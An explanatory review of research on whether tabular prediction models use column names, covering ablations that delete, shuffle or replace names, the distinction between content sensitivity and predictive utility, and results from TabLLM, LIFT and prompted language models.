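# Do tabular prediction models rely on column names? Evidence from removing, shuffling and replacing them

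## How column names reach a prediction model

Tabular prediction means predicting one entry in a row of a table from the other entries in that row. For example, a bank that wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan keeps a table of past applicants, with one row per person, one column per fact about them (age, income, years in the job) and a last column that records whether they repaid. That last column is the target. The model receives labelled rows, which include the target, and predicts the target for rows that lack it.

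For most of the history of machine learning, prediction models received only the values in a table, and the column names were there for the analyst. Language models take text as input, so they can use the names too. The name "blood pressure" can let a model draw on what it learned from medical writing, which the numbers in the column do not contain. Researchers have tried to measure how much this matters by deleting the names, shuffling them between columns or replacing them with meaningless codes, then checking how much worse the predictions get.

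*TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2023) represents a table with *n* rows and *d* columns as a set of pairs (**x**ᵢ, yᵢ), where **x**ᵢ holds the *d* values in row *i* and yᵢ is the target, plus a list of column names F = {f₁, …, f_d}. A conventional model learns a function from **x** to y without using F, while a language model's prediction depends on both **x** and F.

### One row, written three ways

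The Iris dataset, which the statistician Ronald Fisher made famous in 1936, has measurements of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. The target is the species. The first row describes an *Iris setosa*, and without its target it can look like any of these:

```
5.1, 3.5, 1.4, 0.2

sepal_length = 5.1, sepal_width = 3.5, petal_length = 1.4, petal_width = 0.2

X1 = 5.1, X2 = 3.5, X3 = 1.4, X4 = 0.2
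```

Someone who gets the bare list and a few labelled rows in the same form can compare the numbers by position and will soon notice that the third one is small for setosa and larger for the other two species, which is enough to pick out a setosa. Nothing in the list shows that the numbers are lengths or that they belong to a plant. Only position identifies each column, so if a row lacks its second value and has no placeholder for it, every later number is in the wrong position.

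With the names restored, the same person knows that this is a flower with very small petals, and a botanist might guess the species without any labelled rows. The names also reveal where the data came from, because those four names in that order are the column names in one of the most copied files in machine learning.

The version with X1 to X4 uses placeholder names, which distinguish the columns but carry no meaning. A reader can match X3 in one row with X3 in the next even if the order changes, but the names no longer show that the columns describe a flower. The values can still identify the dataset, though, because 5.1, 3.5, 1.4, 0.2 are the opening values of the well-known Iris file. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) found in *Elephants Never Forget* that GPT-4 could reproduce the entire Iris dataset. To make the data unrecognisable, they used the names X1 to X4 and also rescaled the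 values, so that their first row reads 2.65, −2.76, 4.69, 4.33. GPT-4's accuracy on Iris fell from 0.99 with the original data to 0.92 with the disguised version. Because the names and the values changed together, the drop cannot be attributed to the names alone.

Serialisation means writing a table row as text so that a language model can read it. Hegselmann and colleagues define it as a function that takes the column names and values and returns a string, and they add a question after the string. For example, a row from a census table becomes "The age is 42. The education is Master. The gain is 594.", followed by the question of whether this person earns more than 50,000 dollars. They tried nine formats, from plain lists to sentences that a second language model wrote.

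### Models that never receive the names

Gradient-boosted trees, for many years the default choice for tables, consist of many small decision trees built one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree might test whether the value in column 3 is below 2.5. The software may store the column's name for the analyst's convenience, but it does not use the name in the calculation.

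TabPFN works differently but doesn't use column names either. It is a neural network that takes the labelled and unlabelled rows of a new table together and returns its predictions in a single pass, with no training on that table. It learned to do this beforehand from artificial tables, which made up all the pretraining data for a recent version, according to the developer's technical report, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026). Artificial tables have no subject, so a column name would have nothing to refer to. Erol, Pezzoli and Kelahmet (2026) write in *Data Language Models* that TabPFN produces the same internal representation whether a column is headed "patient_glucose" or "feature_3".

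Prior Labs report that TabPFN and its relatives have overtaken gradient-boosted trees as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized standard benchmarks. A model can therefore predict very well without any information about what the columns mean, at least when it has enough labelled rows to learn from.

The label "name-blind" fits the standard TabPFN but not everything built around it. *Towards Pretraining Text Encoders for TabPFN* (Tajjar, Pfefferle and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for free-text columns that writes the column name in front of each text cell before encoding it. Numerical columns still enter the model without their names. Prior Labs also offers a separate version, TabPFN-3-Plus, that accepts text. Below, "TabPFN" means the standard model.

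### Models that receive them

The simplest model that reads column names is an ordinary language model, such as Claude or GPT, with the table in its prompt. The prompt contains some labelled rows, called in-context examples, then a row without its target. The model continues the text with an answer, and its weights do not change. Bordt and colleagues wrote each row as a condition that starts "IF Age = 30, WorkClass = Private" and ends "THEN Income =". In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 20 scientific tables and wrote each value next to its column name, with its unit if the dataset recorded one.

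Other researchers fine-tune a language model on tables, which changes its weights. Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, on a small number of labelled rows from the table in question. The prediction comes from the relative probability that the model gives to each permitted answer, such as "Yes" and "No". In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 on rows from a collection of four million tables, so that the resulting model, TabuLa-8B, could handle tables it was not trained on. On 329 test tables, with no labelled rows, its accuracy was 17 percentage points above random guessing. A name-blind model cannot make predictions in this setting, because without labelled rows it has no way to connect the values to the target.

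Numbers take up a lot of space when written as text, however. Spinaci, Polewczyk and colleagues (2025) point out in *ConTextTab* that TabuLa-8B can use at most 32 labelled rows at a time. Their own model keeps a design close to TabPFN's but also uses the column names. A small text-embedding model turns each name into a vector, a learned layer converts that vector to the right size, and the network adds it to the vector for every cell in the column. The vector for the 5.1 in the first Iris row therefore includes information from the name "sepal_length".

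ConTextTab also uses column names to tell columns apart, which TabPFN does with positional codes. Blanking every name would therefore remove both the columns' meaning and the model's way of distinguishing them, and a test that did this would measure the two effects together. Schema-1, the model that Erol and colleagues present, uses column names along with cell values, a summary of how the values in each column are distributed, and the pattern of missing entries. Its designers require it to produce valid predictions when the names are absent.

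Gradient-boosted trees don't use column names, so renaming every column in a table leaves their predictions exactly the same. This makes such models a natural baseline, since their score shows roughly how well a good learner can predict from the values alone. A language model that beats this score with the same labelled rows may be using the names, but it may also have seen the data before or be better at learning from those rows. A language model could also depend heavily on the names and still score lower because it handles numbers badly. Researchers therefore also need to test the same name-reading model with and without the correct names, and what replaces the names matters a good deal.

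### What a name can do

A column name may also call up domain knowledge, which is what the model learned about the subject in training. For example, a beam's depth affects how far it bends much more than its width does. A model that has learned this from engineering texts can apply it to a new table, provided the column names identify which number is the depth. Ma and colleagues describe such knowledge as a prior, a starting belief that the model then revises using the labelled rows. TabPFN also has a prior, but it learned it from synthetic tables, and that prior is the same whatever the columns represent.

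The reasoning that language models write before they answer shows some trace of this. When the column names were correct, Ma and colleagues found subject terms in this reasoning that were absent from the prompt, such as incisors and molars for tables about teeth. Without the names, the characteristic words were generic, such as "feature" and "numerical". This evidence is only suggestive because, as they acknowledge, the text a model writes may not describe the computation behind its prediction.

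A name can also identify a particular dataset. If the test table was in the training data (contamination), "sepal_length" may lead the model to retrieve memorised rows and their answers without using any botanical knowledge. Removing the names from a well-known table does not necessarily prevent this. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the Iris data with integers as column names and withheld every labelled flower of one species. The model still assigned the withheld species' original label almost perfectly. They read this as memorisation, which seems right given how often the file has been copied, although the labels were also integers, so a gap in the numbering could have provided a hint.

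The remaining possibility is that the name just makes the text more familiar to the model. Replacing "The age is 42" with "The X7 is 42" turns a normal sentence into an odd one. Hegselmann and colleagues note that language models are very sensitive to the details of their input, and they tried natural-sounding formats because these are closer to the text the models trained on. In *Beyond Correctness*, which examines how experiments of this kind go wrong, Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that deleting the names changes the format as well as removing meaning, because a list of name-value pairs becomes a list of values. They also don't assume that all anonymous labels have the same effect. Part of any fall in performance could therefore come from the unfamiliar text. In everyday use, a single column name may have all of these effects at once, and the score alone can't show how much each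 contributes.

### Which of these is a shortcut?

A model's reliance on column names is a shortcut only if it works well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts this way. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and misses a cow on a beach. Another is a pneumonia detector that learned to identify the hospital a scan came from, partly through a metal token visible in the image. By combining this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia, it could score reasonably well while learning little about the disease, but it did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

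Recognising a dataset is a shortcut in this sense, because remembered answers to Iris raise a model's score on Iris but don't help it with a newly collected table. Familiar wording contains no cue to the answer, so it is not a shortcut. It affects how well the model handles its input in general, and it matters mainly because it makes the experiment harder to interpret.

Domain knowledge is harder to classify. It transfers, because knowledge about beams also applies to the next table of beams, and a human engineer would use it too. But like a shortcut, it stops helping when the names are missing and can do harm when they are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and here it depends on what is claimed for the model. Using the names is legitimate if the claim is that the model predicts well from properly labelled tables, but a good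 score that came from the names does not support a claim that it discovers patterns in numbers.

### How the experiments keep score

Accuracy is the share of rows for which a model predicts the correct class. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, which is one third on Iris but 95% on a table where 95% of the patients are healthy. Because this baseline varies between tables, Garnelo and Czarnecki rescale accuracy so that 0 matches the baseline and 1 matches the best conventional model on the original data.

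AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive row a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. R², which is used for numerical targets, is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the target's average.

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average, but R² has no lower limit. When Ma and colleagues gave their language models neither names nor labelled rows, the median R² was −13.4. With names but no labelled rows, it rose to −0.335, which is still worse than predicting the average. A change of 0.05 in one measure has no fixed equivalent in another, so a loss in AUROC cannot be compared directly with a loss in R².

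## What a renaming test can and cannot show

Researchers alter column names in five main ways, and a fall in performance can mean something different under each. Here is an invented row from a table of heart patients, where the target is whether the patient has heart disease. It appears with its correct names and then with each alteration:

```
correct names             age = 58, blood_pressure = 132, cholesterol = 219

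names deleted             58, 132, 219
placeholder names         feature_001 = 58, feature_002 = 132, feature_003 = 219
shuffled names            cholesterol = 58, age = 132, blood_pressure = 219
names from another field  rainfall = 58, soil_depth = 132, slope = 219
two names swapped         age = 58, cholesterol = 132, blood_pressure = 219
```

All six versions contain the same values, and each alteration is the same in every row, so a model with enough labelled rows could learn to predict the target from any of them. The altered versions are controls for the version with the correct names.

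What should happen to the score depends on what the names were doing for the model.

| Control | If names call up domain knowledge | If names call up a known dataset | If names only make the text familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names deleted | Falls, most with few labelled rows | Falls, but only on tables from the training data | Falls, because the format changes too |
| Placeholder names | Falls, most with few labelled rows | Falls, but only on tables from the training data | Falls somewhat, depending on the placeholder |
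| Shuffled names | Falls below the placeholder score | Falls little if the set of names still identifies the table | Falls little |
| Names from another field | Falls to the placeholder score or below | Falls as with placeholder names | Falls little |
| Two names swapped | Falls if the two columns matter differently, with errors in a predictable direction | Falls little | Falls little if the values look alike |

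A drop in score with placeholder names fits all three explanations, but adding another control can narrow them down. Ordinary words from another field read about as naturally as the correct names, so if a model scores well with them and badly with placeholders, the unusual text probably caused the drop. A shuffled score below the placeholder score points to domain knowledge, because a model that didn't use the meaning of the names would probably not do worse with "cholesterol" on the wrong column than with "feature_001". However, shuffling can also produce unusual text, such as an age of 132, and that could lower the score too.

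Swapping two names is the most specific of these tests. Suppose a model has learned that heart disease becomes more common with age, and the experimenter swaps the names "age" and "cholesterol". If the model relies on column names, it should treat high cholesterol values as old age, and its errors should follow that pattern.

None of the five controls separates subject knowledge from memorization of the dataset if the table may have been in the model's training data. Both can depend on what the column names mean, so removing that meaning can weaken both. To tell them apart, researchers need a table that cannot have been in the training data, or a direct test of memorization.

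### The first ablations

An ablation is an experiment that removes or alters one component of a system to find out what it contributes. One of the earliest on column names appears in *LIFT* (Dinh, Zeng and colleagues, 2022). They fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-3 on tables written as text, and compared correct names with shuffled names and with numbered variables (x₁, x₂ and so on). These are their accuracies in percent for one of the two prompt formats they tried, with standard deviations:

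| Dataset | Majority class | Numbered variables | Shuffled names | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMC (contraceptive choice) | 42.7 | 57.7 ± 0.9 | 56.3 ± 2.1 | 57.4 ± 1.1 |
| TAE (teaching ratings) | 35.5 | 65.6 ± 6.6 | 60.2 ± 6.7 | 69.9 ± 9.3 |
| Vehicle (type of vehicle) | 25.9 | 70.2 ± 2.7 | 70.2 ± 5.3 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
| German (credit risk) | 70.0 | 71.3 ± 5.2 | 73.0 ± 1.9 | 72.3 ± 1.7 |

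The results from Dinh and colleagues only partly support their conclusions that correct names help on every dataset except CMC and that shuffling them lowers accuracy by a significant margin. On German, shuffled names did slightly better than correct ones in this format, although correct names led by 2.5 points in the other. The TAE accuracies are consistent with three runs on 31 test rows. If so, the gain over numbered variables is four more correct answers out of 93. The gain is clearest on Vehicle, which is also the only one of three datasets on which a second model, GPT-J, did better with correct names than with either control in both formats.

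The numbered prompts also removed the wording of the categories and the description of the task along with the column names. For a row from TAE, the prompt with correct names includes "native speaker=English speaker" and "semester=summer", and it ends with a question about teaching performance. The numbered version has x₁=1 and x₄=1 in those places and ends with a request for the value of y.

Dinh and colleagues also tried two tables with numerical targets where common knowledge ought to help. One covered insurance costs, with columns including age, body mass index and smoking, and the other covered students' grades. They found no significant improvement from correct names at any of five training-set sizes.

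Hegselmann and colleagues ran a similar comparison in TabLLM but went down to very few labelled rows, including none. Their "List Only Values" condition deletes the names, and "List Permuted Names" attaches them to the wrong columns, with the same shuffle in every row. On three of their nine datasets, with no labelled rows, the AUROC was as follows:

| Dataset | Correct names | Values only | Shuffled names |
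|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Car | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Credit-g | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The Car dataset, which rates cars as purchases, seems to be a clear case of a model using domain knowledge. Without column names the model did no better than chance, and with shuffled names it scored 0.39, which is worse than chance. A model that only lacked information would score near 0.5, so 0.39 means that it tended to rank the cars in the wrong order. For example, if a shuffle puts the name "safety" on the price column, an expensive car looks to the model like a safe one.

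The other two datasets do not fit this pattern. On Bank, the model did better with the wrong names than with the right ones. On Credit-g, which covers 1,000 loan applicants, it did best with no names.

Hegselmann and colleagues concluded from the nine-dataset averages that the model uses the column names and their pairing with the correct values, mainly when labelled rows are scarce. Shuffling the names made a difference only up to 16 labelled rows. They also kept the names but consistently swapped the values within each column. On Income, the census table, this lowered the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.26 with no labelled rows, compared with 0.65 for shuffled names, so the model depended more on the values than on the names.

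The TabLLM results agree only partly with those of the earlier study, LIFT. Dinh and colleagues saw gains from column names in LIFT when they trained on all the available rows, where names should matter least according to TabLLM. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own tests went down to far fewer rows. Chance may also explain some of the gains in LIFT, given the spread in its accuracies.

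### Content sensitivity and predictive utility

Both studies compare the correct names with something worse, and it is tempting to read the gap as the benefit of having the names. Sheem and colleagues argue that this mixes up two quantities. Let Q be a model's performance, measured so that higher is better. They define:

```
content sensitivity = Q(correct names) − Q(altered names)

predictive utility  = Q(correct names) − Q(reference)
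```

Altered names, such as shuffled ones, carry a different meaning from the correct names. The reference removes the names' meaning and changes nothing else. A model is content-sensitive if its predictions depend on which names it receives. Names have predictive utility if the correct ones make the predictions better than names that carry no meaning.

Subtracting Q(reference) from the first line and adding it back gives the identity that links them:

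```
Q(correct) − Q(altered) = [Q(correct) − Q(reference)] + [Q(reference) − Q(altered)]

content sensitivity     = predictive utility          + harm from the altered names
```

Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.70 with the correct names, 0.70 with placeholders and 0.60 with shuffled names. Its content sensitivity is 0.10 because shuffling the names made its predictions worse, but its predictive utility is zero because the correct names gave it no advantage over placeholders.

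The last term can also be negative. If a model predicts better with shuffled names than with placeholders, content sensitivity is smaller than predictive utility, so a shuffling experiment understates how much the names help.

Sheem and colleagues set three criteria for a suitable reference. *Removal* means that the component under test is gone. *Preservation* means that all other information remains in the same form, including which value belongs to which column. *Setup* means that the model and the way it learns stay the same. Shuffling the names, or swapping two of them, fails on removal because their meanings are still in the prompt. Names from another field replace the original meaning with a new one, so they are also an altered control. Deleting the names fails on preservation because it also changes the format. Placeholder names can meet all three criteria.

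Sheem and colleagues call predictive utility "not separately evaluable" in the comparisons that have no suitable reference. They distinguish this from an "unresolved" result, where a suitable reference exists but the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Their experiments with TransTab, a model that reads column names, show why a renaming test should preserve column identity. They trained the model from scratch on rows from two tables with different layouts. It predicted better when matching columns shared a meaningless identifier across both tables than when each table had its own identifiers. Restoring the real names brought no clear further gain. In that setting, the names helped by linking matching columns, which meaningless identifiers can do just as well.

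A further experiment shows how much content sensitivity depends on the choice of alteration. Sheem and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees to transfer predictions between American and Korean health surveys, and added rules about direction, for example that systolic blood pressure rises with age. The correct rules reduced the error by 0.183 standard deviations of the target compared with reversed rules, but made practically no difference compared with random rules (−0.001) or no rules (−0.002). A researcher who had compared them only with reversed rules might have wrongly reported a large benefit.

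### TabLLM with placeholder names

Sheem and colleagues then went back to TabLLM and added the missing condition. They kept its list format, the order of the columns and the values, and replaced the names with feature_001, feature_002 and so on. The original software no longer runs directly, so they had to adapt it. As a check, they repeated the three original conditions on all nine datasets, and 21 of the 27 average scores came within 0.015 AUROC of the published ones. With no labelled rows, they obtained these differences in AUROC:

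| Dataset | Content sensitivity | Predictive utility | Harm from shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | −0.032 | +0.089 | −0.121 |
| Blood | +0.038 | +0.114 | −0.076 |
| California | +0.084 | +0.053 | +0.031 |
| Car | +0.409 | +0.300 | +0.108 |
| Credit-g | +0.066 | −0.003 | +0.069 |
| Diabetes | +0.087 | +0.164 | −0.077 |
| Heart | −0.010 | −0.021 | +0.011 |
| Income | +0.139 | +0.074 | +0.066 |
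| Jungle | +0.230 | +0.025 | +0.206 |
| Mean | +0.112 | +0.088 | +0.024 |

On Credit-g, the same model's results make column names look helpful, useless or harmful, depending on the control. The correct names scored 0.066 higher than the shuffled ones, with a confidence interval that just excludes zero (0.005 to 0.129). Compared with placeholders, the difference was −0.003 (−0.047 to +0.039). These two results differ because the shuffled names scored 0.069 below the placeholders, and 0.069 − 0.003 = 0.066. Compared with the published values-only condition, which has no names, the correct names scored 0.13 lower.

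Bank shows the opposite pattern. The model scored 0.089 higher with the correct names than with the placeholders, with an interval from 0.078 to 0.101. It scored 0.032 lower with the correct names than with the shuffled ones, because the shuffled names raised the score by 0.121 over the placeholders. The comparison with shuffled names alone would suggest that the model does not benefit from the correct names.

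It is not clear why wrong names would work so much better than placeholders. Ordinary words may suit a language model better than "feature_007", which would be the familiar-text effect. The shuffled names also keep banking vocabulary in the prompt, which may help. Or the result may be due to chance, since the test used only one shuffle.

Jungle has the largest distortion. Its content sensitivity of 0.230 is the second highest of the nine datasets, but nearly 90% of that comes from the harm caused by shuffled names.

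The averages are much closer together, at +0.112 and +0.088, and both intervals exclude zero. Hegselmann and colleagues were therefore right that column names help this model when it has no labelled rows, although the average utility would be only about 0.06 without the Car dataset. On individual datasets, the shuffled control can get the size of the effect badly wrong, and even its direction.

A positive utility doesn't show how the names helped. Placeholders remove the subject knowledge in the names, but they also remove one of the cues a model might use to recognise a public dataset, and all nine datasets are public. They also change the wording, and Sheem and colleagues tested how much the choice of placeholders matters.

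### The choice of placeholder

They made 24 sets of placeholders for each dataset. All the sets used the same identifiers and differed only in which column got which number. The numbers have no meaning, so the assignment should not matter.

Average utility over the nine datasets stayed positive under all 24 assignments, between +0.088 and +0.124, but individual datasets varied far more. On Heart, the estimates ranged from −0.021 to +0.143. The range crossed zero on four of the nine datasets (California, Credit-g, Heart and Jungle), so a researcher who tested only one assignment could report that names help or that they hurt on each of these datasets, depending on the assignment chosen.

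Some of this variation could be noise from the finite number of test rows. Sheem and colleagues estimated that noise by resampling the rows, and found that between 79% and 99.7% of the variation remained after they subtracted it. A stricter test is whether the sign changes, which requires one assignment to be clearly below zero and another clearly above. Only Jungle met it, ranging from −0.020 (interval −0.031 to −0.008) to +0.083 (0.069 to 0.096).

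The average utility was lowest, at +0.088, for the plain assignment, in which the numbers run in order down the list. The score with correct names was the same in every comparison, so the model's score with placeholders was highest when they were in order. A list numbered in order is probably more familiar to a language model than one numbered out of order, so this looks like a small effect of familiar text within the placeholder condition.

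Changing the placeholder's wording had a similar effect. Average utility was +0.089 with labels like "feature_001", +0.079 with "Variable A" and +0.072 with "Field A". The average benefit of the names is therefore fairly secure for this model, but a benefit of a few hundredths on one dataset could easily depend on the placeholder.

### Labelled rows as a substitute for names

The benefit also shrinks as the model receives labelled rows, which TabLLM uses for fine-tuning. Sheem and colleagues measured average utility at four sizes:

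| Labelled rows | Predictive utility | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.088 | 0.034 to 0.153 |
| 4 | +0.073 | 0.012 to 0.144 |
| 32 | +0.035 | 0.017 to 0.054 |
| 512 | +0.007 | 0.003 to 0.011 |

At 512 rows the names still help, but by less than 0.01. Their utility fell as rows were added under all 24 placeholder assignments, but much less regularly on individual datasets. It was lower at 512 rows than at zero on seven of the nine datasets, and fell at every step on only two.

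Labelled rows can replace the names because they contain some of the same information. A model that has learned from medical texts that blood glucose matters for diabetes can use this immediately if the column is named "blood glucose". If the column is named "feature_002", the model has to learn from examples that high values go with diabetes, and it has done so after a few hundred rows. In a related experiment that matched columns across health surveys, the gap between the condition with extra knowledge and the reference narrowed mostly because the reference improved more.

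A model can also get information from the values that it would otherwise get from the names. Sheem and colleagues built artificial targets and gave a model an extra number computed from other columns. The extra number improved the model's score by 0.002 when the model also had those columns, and by 0.242 when it didn't.

TabLLM's values-only condition suggests that something similar happens with column names. With no labelled rows, the model reached an AUROC of 0.73 on Income without column names and 0.79 with them. A cell containing "Master" is recognisably about education even without a heading, so the name adds little, but a number such as 132 is much harder to interpret without one. A figure for how much names help is therefore incomplete without the number of labelled rows and a description of what the cells contain.

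### An audit of published claims

Sheem and colleagues audited how often published ablations use a control that fits their claim. They screened 12 studies of models that use meaning in tables and kept the nine that altered or removed some meaningful input, such as column names, descriptions or links to a knowledge graph. These nine contained 25 comparisons. Two people, one of them a co-author of the audit, coded each study's claim and whether its control could support it.

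Eighteen comparisons came with an explicit claim that the meaningful input improves prediction. Only one, from TabuLa-8B, had a control that met all three criteria. Eleven had controls that failed at least one criterion, and the other six were not described in enough detail to tell. Three of the four claims that predictions depend on which content the model receives had a suitable control.

LIFT's shuffled names, for example, support the claim that pairing names with the right columns matters, but not the claim that names improve prediction, because shuffling leaves their meanings in the prompt. One of LIFT's two prompts without names failed on preservation because it also left out the task description and category labels. TabLLM is not among the eleven failures because the coders found no explicit claim of predictive utility attached to its ablations.

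At first, the two coders agreed completely on removal but agreed on preservation for only 15 of the 25 comparisons. Cohen's kappa for preservation was 0.265, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Sheem and colleagues then split preservation and setup into six narrower checks, covering the other predictive values, the identity of the columns, the width of the input, its format, the model, and the learning procedure. The same two coders independently recoded all 25 comparisons, noting the passage that supported each answer.

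They agreed on 105 of the 150 individual checks. On the most important verdicts, those on the 18 claims of predictive utility, they agreed in 15 cases (kappa 0.693). They settled the remaining disagreements together by rereading the source passages.

This is a reasonable repair, but it leaves the figure of one in 18 somewhat uncertain. The same people did the recoding, using the audit's own criteria, and 30% of the individual checks still produced different answers. Nine studies from one reading list also don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. The finding that many comparisons fail is more secure, because 11 of the 18 claims would lack a suitable control even if all six uncertain controls turned out to be suitable. A claim without a suitable control may still be true. For example, column names did help TabLLM on the nine-dataset average, although its original ablations could not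 establish this.

### How much changes when the names stay

A language model may change many of its predictions when the same row is presented in a different format. If a researcher replaces the column names with placeholders and 15% of the predictions change, that result alone is therefore not strong evidence that the model relies on the names. A renaming experiment also needs a noise floor, which is the amount of change that alterations unrelated to the question would produce.

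*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) measured this for seven recent models. Three were ordinary language models, including GPT-6 Luna, and four were decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Each model classified 3,481 rows from ten datasets in their original form, an array of values with a description of the columns, and again after they were rewritten as lists, sentences, JSON objects or Markdown tables.

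Zhang and colleagues kept every cell and column name in each rewrite, and checked this by recovering the original request from the rewrite. Their results therefore cannot show whether the models rely on column names, but they do show how much a prediction can change when all the names are kept.

Changing the format altered 12% to 21% of each model's classifications. Reordering the columns, with each name still attached to its values, altered 15% to 23%. The share of rows whose predicted class changed under at least one of the six table rewrites ranged from 32% for Qwen3.8-27B to 43% for GPT-6 Luna. Models can also give different answers to identical requests, so Zhang and colleagues measured that separately. For the models with public weights, the format changes altered about ten times as many classifications as repeating the same request.

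Overall performance changed much less. Macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and then averages over the classes, shifted by under a point for some models but by up to seven for others. The altered predictions were mostly on borderline rows, where the models were right about as often as wrong, so gains and losses largely cancelled out. For example, if a rewrite changes 150 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, 77 from right to wrong and 73 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

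The number of changed predictions and the change in score therefore need separate noise floors. For these models, switching from an array to a list might alter 15% of predictions, so a renaming that alters the same share is weak evidence that they rely on column names. A drop of several points in the score is better evidence, but formatting alone could cause even that in the less stable models. Tests that delete the names are especially prone to this problem.

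TabLLM's published results give a rough threshold of about 0.05, below which that model's utility score could reflect phrasing alone. Hegselmann and colleagues wrote the same rows as a list and as sentences, with the correct names in both. With no labelled rows, switching from the list to sentences raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 on Income and from 0.56 to 0.61 on Blood, and by 0.03 or 0.04 on Bank, Car and Diabetes. Rewording the question mattered less. Across five wordings, the standard deviation was at most 0.02 on every dataset except Heart, where it was 0.04. The utility of +0.300 on Car is therefore far too large for phrasing to explain. The +0.025 on Jungle could be due to phrasing even though its confidence interval excludes zero, because that interval covers only the choice of test rows.

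A researcher could also reduce the share of predictions that change because of formatting alone by looking only at high-confidence predictions. Among the quarter of rows where each decision model gave its answer the highest probability, Zhang and colleagues found that 0.9% to 3.1% changed under any rewrite of the table. If placeholder names changed a tenth of those predictions, formatting alone would be unlikely to explain it.

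## Prompted language models with names removed, shuffled or replaced

TabLLM was a fine-tuned model tested on public datasets. Today people more often put the table in the prompt of a much larger model. Ma and colleagues ran renaming tests on five models used this way, three proprietary (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and two with public weights (DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B). Most of their tables were ones the models were unlikely to have seen.

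The 20 tables come from nine scientific fields, including structural engineering, soil mechanics, drug solubility, dental anatomy and urban transport. Each has 113 to 821 rows and 4 to 30 input columns. The target is always a number, such as the width of a tooth in millimetres.

For each table, Ma and colleagues held out about 50 test rows and gave the model between 0 and 100 labelled rows. The model returned one number per test row, with extended reasoning switched off. They repeated this with five random draws of rows. When rows came in groups, such as several teeth from one person, they kept each group together in either the labelled rows or the test rows.

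The prompt without names contained the same values in the same order and called the target "target value". Seven conventional models received the same labelled rows. The strongest were TabPFN, gradient-boosted trees and a random forest, which averages many separately trained trees.

### The gain from names, from 0 to 100 labelled rows

These are the median R² values for the five language models together, with TabPFN for comparison:

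| Labelled rows | Without names | With names | Gain from names | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.4 | −0.335 | 13.1 | – |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.346 | 0.343 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.311 | 0.547 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 25 | 0.582 | 0.745 | 0.163 | 0.657 |
| 50 | 0.762 | 0.849 | 0.087 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.040 | 0.908 |

The huge gain in the first row means little because a model given only a few bare numbers has no information about the target's scale. Even with names, predictions without labelled rows were poor. The best possible linear rescaling would have raised R² to only 0.107, so the names alone barely helped the models distinguish high-target rows from low ones.

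Given only five labelled rows, the models explained about a third of the variance with column names, but without them did about as well as always predicting the average. Each model's median R² rose by 0.25 to 0.51 with names, and R² rose in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and table. The gain was smallest on a table of drug solubility in polymers, and among the smaller ones on two other chemistry tables. The columns of all three have the names of molecular descriptors, which convey little about the subject, so smaller gains are what one would expect if names help through their meaning.

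At five rows, the language models' whole lead over TabPFN came from the column names. Without names, the five models together matched the conventional baselines at five and ten rows, then fell behind TabPFN from 25 rows onwards. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, fell behind only at 100 rows. At 25 rows without names, they still scored 0.707 and 0.726, above TabPFN's 0.657.

In the table, five labelled rows with column names gave a slightly better score than ten without, and 50 with names beat 100 without. Including names therefore improved the score roughly as much as doubling the number of labelled rows, across the whole range. The gain in R² from names shrinks as rows are added, partly because doubling the data also helps less and less.

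All these gains are differences between medians, and the median table without names may not be the median table with them. For Qwen3.5-397B at 100 rows, the median is 0.031 lower with names than without. Ma and colleagues also paired runs with and without names that used the same model, table and labelled rows, and took a robust average of the differences. By this paired estimate, names added 0.299 at five rows and 0.030 at 100, and the effect at 100 was positive for every model, including Qwen.

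Researchers disagree somewhat about why the gain shrinks. In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) found that examples made four models rely less on scientific knowledge from training, even when the same formula had generated the examples. They warn that examples may displace the knowledge they are meant to support. Ma and colleagues regard the same shift as sensible updating, since a starting belief should count for less as data accumulate. On their tables, the median score with names rose every time they added rows, so the shift did no visible harm overall.

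### Rescaled values and wrong names

Ma and colleagues ran their other controls at five labelled rows, where names mattered most. Each figure is the gain in R² over a matching prompt without names:

| Control | Difference between medians | Paired estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct names | +0.343 | +0.299 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | +0.234 | +0.189 |
| Shuffled names | +0.046 | +0.097 |
| Names from another field | −0.063 | −0.010 |

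The rescaled version multiplies or divides every column, including the target, by its own undisclosed factor of between 5 and 31.6. An 8 mm tooth might become 120 mm. The names still belong to the right columns and the order of sizes is unchanged, but the model can no longer use what it knows about the usual size of a tooth. About two thirds of the gain remained. Rescaling also makes memorised rows a less likely explanation for the gain, because the numbers in the prompt would no longer match them.

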